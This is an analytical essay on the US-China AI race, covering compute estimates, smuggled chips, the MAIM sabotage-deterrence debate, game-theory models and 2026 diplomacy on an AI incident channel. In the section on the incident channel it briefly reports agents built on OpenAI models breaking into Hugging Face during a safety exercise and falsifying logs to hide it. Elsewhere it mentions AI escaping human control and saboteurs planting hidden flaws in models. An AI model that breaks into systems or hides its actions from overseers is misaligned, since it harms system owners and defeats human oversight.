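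One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Epoch's researchers worked from satellite images rather than official figures. They counted and measured the cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred the electrical power from that. They then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. They checked their figure of 286 megawatts for four buildings against the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts), according to the Spanish technology site Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. An error of a quarter either way would hardly change the comparison with Colossus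 2.

Comparing single sites may understate China's total computing power, because China could spread its chips over many smaller data centres. That would hinder the largest training runs much more than it would hinder serving customers. Two ChinaTalk writers tried to estimate the national total. One counted chips and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much work China's AI systems do and got 2.8 million.

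ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that the two estimates could match because their errors happen to cancel out. The second method finds that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that only 20% of its chips are working at any moment. The total would be 1.9 million if the true share were 30%, and 5.6 million if it were 10%.

China's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend 950 is roughly half as powerful as Nvidia's four-year-old H100, and Nvidia's B300 has about seven times the raw speed of the Ascend 950 series, according to Heffernan. China also struggles to make enough chips. At SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, only about 26% of the advanced chips on each wafer work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC.

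Fast memory is even scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's total computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei is narrowing the gap, but far too slowly to close it before 2030.

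DeepSeek is the best-known company trying to manage with Huawei's chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript of remarks by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek reportedly uses about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, said to match about 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. TechNode reported in December 2026 that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Answering users' questions is easier than training a frontier model, but every Huawei chip used for it frees an Nvidia chip for training.

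### Smuggled and rented chips

China gets much of its AI computing power from smuggled American chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, according to the Fortune commentary. The Institute for Progress estimates that chips rented abroad supply another quarter. Counting only legal sales and Chinese production would overestimate the American lead. The better estimates try to include the hidden chips, but they are uncertain because smugglers don't report their sales.

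Legal sales are also growing. US regulators have approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. If all arrived and each was as fast as an H100, they would add about a third to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

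Rented chips may be the easiest for Washington to take away. A White House official accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips in Thailand, The Straits Times reported, and Beijing has disputed the allegations. After the new American licence rules came into force in November, The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses its overseas Nvidia chips completely. The newspaper did not name its sources, and Moonshot has reason to overstate the harm. But the claim is easy to check. If Moonshot releases no major model by late 2027, the American controls are probably working and widening the gap between the two countries.

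### Electricity, money and researchers

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2025 it added more than eight times as much new generating capacity. Heffernan thinks energy will decide the AI race. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of the power they need by 2028.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that power is no use to an AI company without chips. Heffernan's own figures support her point about chips. He estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity. Electricity could become decisive if a lack of power stalled American growth while China's chip output rose sharply, but such a rise in chip output is unlikely before 2030.

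The gap in investment is easier to see. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) notes that these figures leave out much of the money that China's government channels through its own funds. Capital spending by the largest technology companies may be a fairer comparison. Goldman Sachs projected $764 billion for five American companies in 2026 and about $102 billion for four Chinese ones, or seven and a half to one. Capital spending still doesn't measure results, and Chinese companies spend less partly because they can't buy the chips they want.

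Counts of researchers depend heavily on whether they record where people studied or where they work. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and more of them are staying there. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. People of Chinese origin make up 35.7% of the top researchers in the United States.

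Both sets of figures can be right. The 87 had already chosen America by 2019, so their choice is weak evidence about students graduating in Beijing now. Chinese laboratories also have fewer people and pay them less. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese salaries are around an eighth of American ones.

### Use in industry and the armed forces

China may be ahead in putting AI to work in factories. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But many of these are ordinary welding arms that use little modern AI, so the figures reflect the size of Chinese manufacturing more than its use of AI. In written testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan described an official "AI Plus" programme to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and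 government services. The programme is only a statement of intent, though, and Qian complains that foreigners often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

The ranking is reversed when measured by revenue, with China's six leading AI companies together earning about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Revenue understates the use of Chinese models, because most of the best ones are free to download. Chinese models often top the usage charts on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, but developers who compare models there may care more about price than most customers do.

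Military adoption of AI matters most for war but has the worst data, and no public figures allow a comparison of the two countries. The United States has used AI targeting systems in war, which gives it experience that China lacks, but outsiders know little about what China's armed forces have built. Cyber skills are one of the few parts of the military balance that anyone has measured, and the United States has a clear lead in them.

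### Which changes would be a warning

A shift of a few points on a public ranking is almost useless for judging the danger of war. A rapid change in how far Chinese models lag on difficult, private tests of cyber skills and AI research would be a better warning sign. If CAISI found Chinese models six months behind in one report and 12 months behind in the next, Chinese officials would probably have noticed the wider gap too.

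Even those tests would miss a jump in the capability of models used only inside a company. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for about six weeks before its limited release. If American companies began keeping their best models to themselves for six months or a year while AI did more and more of their research, the real gap might grow without any change in the published one.

The clearest sign that China was sprinting to superintelligence would be a government order for companies to pool their chips. Chinese AI companies compete fiercely, and according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, it would be difficult to concentrate their computing power. If Beijing forced Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek to hand over their best chips to a single project, it would be accepting large commercial losses to reach the frontier. That would be much stronger evidence of a state-led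 race than another good model from Moonshot.

Analysts also need to watch what officials believe. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to feel safe, and none had a clear answer. Without one, American leaders may treat any Chinese progress as a threat, even when the gap is growing.

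## Whether threats to sabotage AI projects would deter or escalate

Fear of a rival's progress might also restrain governments, if each knew the other would sabotage any attempt to pull far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. Their critics mostly agree that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous, but several think threats of sabotage would make it more dangerous.

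### How MAIM would work

The trigger is a bid for dominance, in which one state tries to get so far ahead in AI that no rival could resist it. The clearest example is AI research that runs without human researchers, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. They imagine 10,000 copies of an expert AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

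A rival would have two reasons to interfere with the leading state's AI project. The leading state could use its AI to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of the AI, which could then threaten everyone, including the leading state's allies. The second reason goes beyond the usual motive for preventive attack because it applies even to a government that trusts the leading state's intentions.

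The response would begin with espionage. The next step would be covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues place model theft at the same step. After that, a state could openly attack data centres or their power supply, first with cyber weapons and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Only the last two steps could count as open conflict as defined here, so MAIM could operate for years without the public noticing.

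Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM is already "the default". They argue that data centres above ground cannot survive hypersonic missiles. Underground ones would take three to five times as long to build, the project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction. A state that wanted a monopoly on superintelligence would therefore have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. They argue that this deterrent needs no treaty, as long as governments recognise their situation.

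Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend MAIM, because they think the standoff needs maintenance. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. Governments could likewise agree not to fortify their largest data centres. They could also build these centres far from cities, explain in advance how they would respond to various provocations, and improve their cyber weapons so that they would not need missiles. Inspections would help them tell a superintelligence project from a data centre that runs chatbots. The inspectors might be AI systems that reported only whether a site was complying, so that no secrets leaked. Hendrycks and colleagues see these measures as a way to buy time for better verification, and do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

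### Seven differences from nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney, researchers at the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. They doubt that MAIM clearly meets any of them.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | A nuclear launch is unmistakable | AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which to act |
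| Visibility | Governments can see missiles coming | Outsiders may not know what a rival's AI can do, or where it is |
| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | Attackers can imitate another country's hackers |
| Ability to respond after an attack | Enough weapons would survive | Nobody knows what an attack by advanced AI would leave intact |
| Reliable effect | Retaliation would devastate the attacker | Sabotage may fail, or the victim may rebuild |
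| Control of the technology | Warheads do not launch themselves | Advanced AI might escape human control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know how deterrence works | Governments do not yet think in these terms |

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to this and other criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say MAIM should not be judged by the standard of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM stops a dangerous project before the project succeeds rather than threatening revenge for an attack. They argue that the saboteur does not need to survive a first strike, and that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They see American action against Iran's nuclear programme as the closer parallel.

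Iran is a poor example of a peaceful standoff. Years of sabotage did not persuade it to stop enriching uranium, and in June 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear sites. China, unlike Iran, could also retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Michael Mazarr, a RAND strategist, thinks MAIM reverses Cold War logic. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would require both sides to be constantly ready to strike first. He had already criticised the idea with two colleagues in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories almost to the point of paranoia.

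### Would anyone see the moment coming?

A government must know how far a project has got to sabotage it in time. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, warns against judging progress by chips, computing power and data centres alone. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials and AI developers with R1, a model that needed far less hardware than its American rivals.

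Arnold describes two mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a superintelligence project, leading the United States to sabotage it needlessly. Or they might miss a new kind of model that put China decisively ahead. A country could lose its independence by making the second mistake, so a frightened government would tend to risk the first. Each side would also know that the other was thinking this way, which gives both a reason to act early.

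Spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to catch up with it. An agent who got into a laboratory to check for an intelligence recursion could also steal the method. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China, because American laboratories have lax security and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate. This is mildly reassuring, because China has more reason to consider sabotage while the United States leads, and it is better if the country more likely to attempt sabotage is also better informed.

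Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. They are right about the source of the danger, but MAIM also makes bad intelligence more dangerous, at least until the inspections exist, because governments following it would act on that intelligence.

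Even with perfect intelligence, a government would not know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem", because a state can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge number of AI systems designing their own successors would be a clear enough red line. Anthropic's growing use of AI in its own research suggests that the line would not be clear. A Chinese official following that change would not be able to name the month when the company crossed it, and if China waited until AI did all the work, it might be too late to act.

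A better reply is that threats can deter even when they are vague. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no country has taken down the American power grid.

AI may also advance too quickly for threats of sabotage to work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, argues that a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give rivals months or years, and that governments could agree on earlier red lines if those projections proved wrong. MAIM is most useful if AI advances fast enough to threaten rivals but slowly enough for them to react.

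### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Rehman and his co-authors doubt that the threat would deter a determined state, because giving up an AI project would leave the state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 100 to a state and losing its project is worth nothing. If giving up is also worth nothing, the state should race even if its chance of success is tiny. But if it can instead develop AI more slowly alongside its rival, and that is worth 40, it should race only if it has a better than 40% chance of finishing before saboteurs stop it. MAIM therefore depends as much on an attractive alternative to racing as on a frightening threat.

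Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against a state that could not be deterred. The state would have to divert money from research to protection. It might also choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous ones. If it carried on, other governments would at least know what it intended.

The effect of a delay depends on how far China is behind the United States. If China is seven months behind and sabotage delays the leading American project by six months, the lead shrinks to one month. If China is two years behind, it would have to repeat the attack several times, risking exposure each time. It would also have to deal with other American laboratories, since Arnold counts at least a dozen developing frontier models.

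In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so. Either might make American commanders afraid to use those models in war, which would make a decisive advantage harder to get.

### Hidden and scattered projects

A government could try to protect its project by burying it or spreading it over many sites. Wildeford and Delaney expect improvements in distributed training, in which data centres far apart work on one model, to make spreading it easier. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

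Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that give off too much heat to put underground easily. They add that its supply chains are fragile, and that spending time and money on protecting everything would slow a project down. These are good reasons to think a capable state could disrupt a rival's best project today, but weaker reasons to think it could stop a whole country's AI industry, which is what Mazarr has in mind.

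The two camps also disagree about whether protecting AI projects is good. Hidden missile submarines make both sides safer, but a hidden data centre might protect the project that the rival fears. Hendrycks and Khoja would therefore treat a refusal to stop fortifying as evidence of hostile intentions. But companies also guard their models against criminals and competitors, and Beijing could mistake a sensible security upgrade for preparation for a bid for dominance.

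### Would it stay limited?

The victim of sabotage might retaliate with greater force. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and leave the American project alone. MAIM would then fail because the threat of sabotage was not believable.

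This American threat is much the same one Hendrycks and Khoja use to show that vague red lines work. It supports that point but weakens their larger argument, because if an ambiguous nuclear threat has protected the American power grid, it may protect American data centres too.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main answer on escalation is that the race itself creates the danger. They argue that escalating in small steps would give both sides chances to stop and talk, and that early sabotage would warn the victim that it had gone too far. They also describe sabotage as self-defence, because the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor. Americans would probably not see it that way. Wildeford and Delaney note that people now regard training an AI model as a normal business activity and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such attitudes to change, as they did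 with nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930, but attitudes would have to change quickly for MAIM to work before 2030.

More than two countries could be involved. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if *any* rival finds it intolerable, so the most nervous rival would effectively decide how far a project could go. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it could neither disrupt nor steal the leader's work. Even a limited Russian operation could raise tensions between Washington and Beijing if American investigators mistakenly blamed China.

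RAND exercises provide some evidence of how American officials might approach such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised on the US response to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to the first country to reach it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The US would need those procedures to move carefully up an escalation ladder.

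### Where the 25% estimate comes from

One estimate puts the chance that MAIM will work roughly as described at 25%. People sometimes attribute this to IAPS, but it is Delaney's personal judgement. He multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
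- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out damaging sabotage and the United States does not back down. The second number is more worrying, but it is not the probability of war, because the sabotage might consist only of cyberattacks and the United States might simply rebuild in better-protected places.

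Delaney sets no deadline, so neither figure is a forecast for 2030. He also points out that the steps affect one another. If Chinese leaders expect fierce retaliation, they are less likely to attack, and if American leaders expect to back down, they may not race openly.

### What the game models show

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses game theory to study the incentives. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x*, below one half, of getting there first. If both choose the same pace, their chances are equal. If at least one accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

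The table uses the invented values *A* = 100, *B* = 20, *x* = 0.25 and *c* = 10. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China: normal pace | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **United States: normal pace** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **United States: accelerated** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets more by accelerating, and the same is true for China. Both therefore end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This prisoner's dilemma arises whenever

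(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by being the only one to accelerate, which is 20 here.

If the shared risk *c* rises to 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 50, less than the 60 it would get if both kept to a normal pace, so neither wants to accelerate first. But a country that expects the other to accelerate should still accelerate too, because it would get 30 instead of 10. Mutual restraint and an all-out race are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do.

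Repetition can also help. Suppose the countries choose again each round until one of them reaches AGI, and each promises to accelerate for good if the other does so even once. Leaving out the profits they make along the way, restraint holds if

*c* > *h*(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

where *h* is the chance that AGI arrives in any given round. With the original cost of 10, restraint holds as long as *h* is below one half. A country that cheats gains only if AGI happens to arrive before the other side reacts. So cooperation is easier while AGI is far off and harder when it may be close. The result also assumes that each country notices cheating after one round, which brings back the problem of observing AI projects.

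The model suggests how a threat of sabotage could help, although sabotage is not one of its options. If the threat reduced a lone racer's chance of winning from 75% to 60%, racing alone would be worth 58, slightly less than the 60 from mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. This is the best case for MAIM because it leaves out the harm from any fighting that the sabotage might cause.

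Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, includes sabotage as an option in the game and reaches a much bleaker result. When the United States and China play once, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Hendrycks and colleagues hope instead that the threat of sabotage will be a strong enough deterrent that nobody has to carry it out.

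Root then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, found that repetition could support restraint. Because the studies disagree on this point, the fact that the two countries will keep dealing with each other gives little reason to expect restraint. The two studies agree more closely about shared danger. In Root's last version, the risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI build up over time and could give both countries a reason to cooperate.

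These models are more useful for explaining incentives than for predicting what governments will do. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but one government might fear losing control of AI while the other fears only losing the race. The first government then could not count on its rival's restraint, however large the shared danger actually was.

### Protection, punishment and reassurance

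In his chapter for Perry World House and RAND, Mueller, one of Rehman's co-authors, describes other ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. A government can make an attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish the attacker, or give its rival less reason to attack.

Protection includes air defences, better computer security, decoys and spare capacity in allied countries. It mostly works without threatening anyone, but it is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. It may also fail to discourage cheap attacks, since a government might try a cyberattack with a small chance of success if it did not expect to be caught.

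Punishment is cheaper, particularly for the United States, which already pays for armed forces designed to deter China. But retaliating only against the attacker's own AI industry may not be enough, because a country that is losing the race might be willing to lose its weaker AI projects to destroy the leader's stronger ones. Threats of harsher retaliation for a small attack may not be believable, and the victim first has to know who attacked. Mueller therefore considers it clearly worthwhile to improve attribution of cyberattacks. Small attacks are the easiest to hide but tend to do less damage.

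Reassurance is meant to make peace more attractive than attack. Mueller notes that Japan went to war in 1941 because its leaders thought their position was desperate, and he thinks Chinese leaders could feel the same way if they expected to lose the AI race. Washington could share technology, be more open about its plans or even deliberately leave its data centres vulnerable. Rivals would judge Washington more by its actions than its words, and benefits that continued only while both sides behaved well would persuade them more than a single concession. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power AGI would bring, but American companies have an incentive to do so because grand claims attract investors.

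These methods can conflict. A country cannot protect its data centres as well as possible and also reassure rivals by leaving them easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people, but putting them near civilians might deter an attack, because retaliation would be more likely.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States focus on protecting itself rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The country would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster even if a rival reached AGI first. If American leaders believed this would work, they would have less reason to attack. The strategy is less certain to calm China, because a resilient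 American project would also be harder for China to stop.

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind, improve their intelligence on each other's progress, and protect their infrastructure and populations from AI-enabled attacks. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to work. But unlike MAIM's threats, a promise not to attack does not require anyone to identify the right moment for sabotage.

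Mazarr's argument against MAIM depends on how superintelligence arrives. He expects it to come in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single breakthrough would let one country dominate the rest. He also sees little sign that either government expects such a breakthrough. If he is right, MAIM would risk war to prevent something that was not going to happen.

If AI research speeds up as much as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, a promise of restraint would be very hard to keep when it mattered most. Resilience would still help against terrorists, criminals and runaway AI, but it might not reassure a government that expected to be powerless within a year. Delaney suggests investing in ways to verify what AI projects are doing, whichever strategy governments prefer. Verification would help prevent mistaken sabotage under MAIM, and under Mazarr's plan it would give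 each side evidence that the other was not about to pull far ahead.

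## Whether diplomacy is restraining the rivalry

Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate both promises of restraint and ways to verify them. President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that they were about to meet a fourth time, which would be a record for one year. So far they have agreed on little about AI, and most of that is only a promise.

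### From Busan to Shenzhen

The meetings grew out of a trade war. In 2025 Trump imposed new tariffs on Chinese goods, China retaliated, and duties peaked at 145%, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026). That October the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce that suspended some tariffs and their newest export restrictions, including China's broad controls on rare earths. China soon suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, satellites and weapons.

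In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) pointed out that this was Xi's wording. The presidents created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment to handle commercial disputes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol, and that the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, called the summit a "maintenance check" with few major results.

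During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments started a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also promised a military memorandum on preventing crises and extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027.

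The United States and China agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to draw up an action plan for the "strategic stability" they had announced in May. China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable.

| Subject | What the two sides agreed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | A channel for telling each other about serious incidents | Nobody has said publicly what it would cover or how it would work |
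| AI dialogue | Talks on risks and benefits, with the next round by November | The presidents discussed AI, but there is no public sign of a separate session |
| Military AI | Humans must take part in military decisions | Nothing in writing |
| Military crises | A memorandum on communication and prevention | Not finished, though two working groups met in November |
| Tariffs | Cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction | No start date |
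| Trade disputes | A Board of Trade | First met by video on 13 November |
| Chinese purchases | Soybeans, other farm goods, and coal in 2027 and 2028 | Soybeans on track, other farm goods far behind, coal not yet due |
| Export controls | Suspension of the harshest measures | In force until January 2027 |

The two governments have carried out more of their promises on trade than on AI, partly because counting soybean purchases is easier than agreeing on how to define an AI incident.

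### A phone line for AI accidents

The incident channel is meant to keep one country from retaliating for something the other's AI system did by accident. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers during a test and shut them down. Washington might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese government unless Beijing explained quickly. Something similar has already happened inside the United States. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

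Paul Triolo, the technology analyst who doubts the usual story of an AI race, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the system. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution added that both leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

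A government might still not disclose an AI accident. If an unreleased American model escaped its developer's control, a warning to Beijing would reveal that the model existed and roughly what it could do. Chinese leaders might find that more alarming than the accident. Governments are therefore more likely to use the channel for incidents the other side would notice anyway.

The governments seem to be moving slowly. In September they said they would establish the channel. By November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* was describing an agreement "in principle to explore" one. On 10 November Bessent said the two governments would use the coming dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*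 (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a session of that dialogue, though officials may have met privately. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably shrunk after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Chinese officials could see Trump's team fighting among themselves and didn't know whom to talk to.

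After returning from Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

### "Any military decisions" or only major ones

Bessent called an understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of the Shenzhen trip. It would go further than the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that it did not appear in any written statement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for all AI.)

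Bessent's descriptions of the agreement between Trump and Xi differ. In remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version would forbid a ship's automatic defences to fire without approval. Navies would be unlikely to accept this, because a person may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. The second would allow nearly everything the armed forces already do. A president who ordered a blockade would satisfy it even if software then chose every target. In the Hoover war game, the AI system that fired on an American ship was defending a fleet, and it is unclear whether that would count as a major operation. The two sides would have had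 to settle this to agree on a written text.

### Talks between the armed forces

Military contacts have made more visible progress. Working groups on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss avoiding unsafe encounters. In September Yang Zhibin, the Chinese general responsible for the Taiwan Strait, met Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific. Talks at that level had been frozen for two years.

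The memorandum on preventing accidents has been harder to finish. The Korea Times reported that disagreement among US administration officials had slowed progress.

These contacts are useful when a collision or mistaken shot could start an accidental war. But China has tended to cut them off when relations turn bad. It cancelled the same naval talks in August 2022 to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. A signed memorandum would help only if China stopped cutting off contact in this way.

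### The declaration with Russia

On 19 November Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, in the first three-way summit of the largest nuclear powers. In their "Declaration toward Peace", they said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons (Anews, *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won*, 2026). All three governments published similar texts (Ozimek, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, 2026). The declaration also covered the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court, but not AI.

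The leaders set no timetable for the nuclear talks and did not mention a treaty to reduce arsenals, according to Reuters reporting cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. Trump wants China in any replacement, but the Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, far fewer than the United States or Russia. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called three-way negotiations "neither fair nor realistic" at this stage.

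The sentence about nuclear war comes from a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Two years later they signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, and in 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on deep cuts in their long-range weapons. At a similar pace, a first treaty would come in late 2028. But such statements don't always lead to arms control. The five oldest nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated the sentence in January 2022, and seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine.

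### What could break the truce

Trump has refused to slow AI development. In September he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop its progress because it was so far ahead, CBS News reported. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi's government said AI must always remain under human control.

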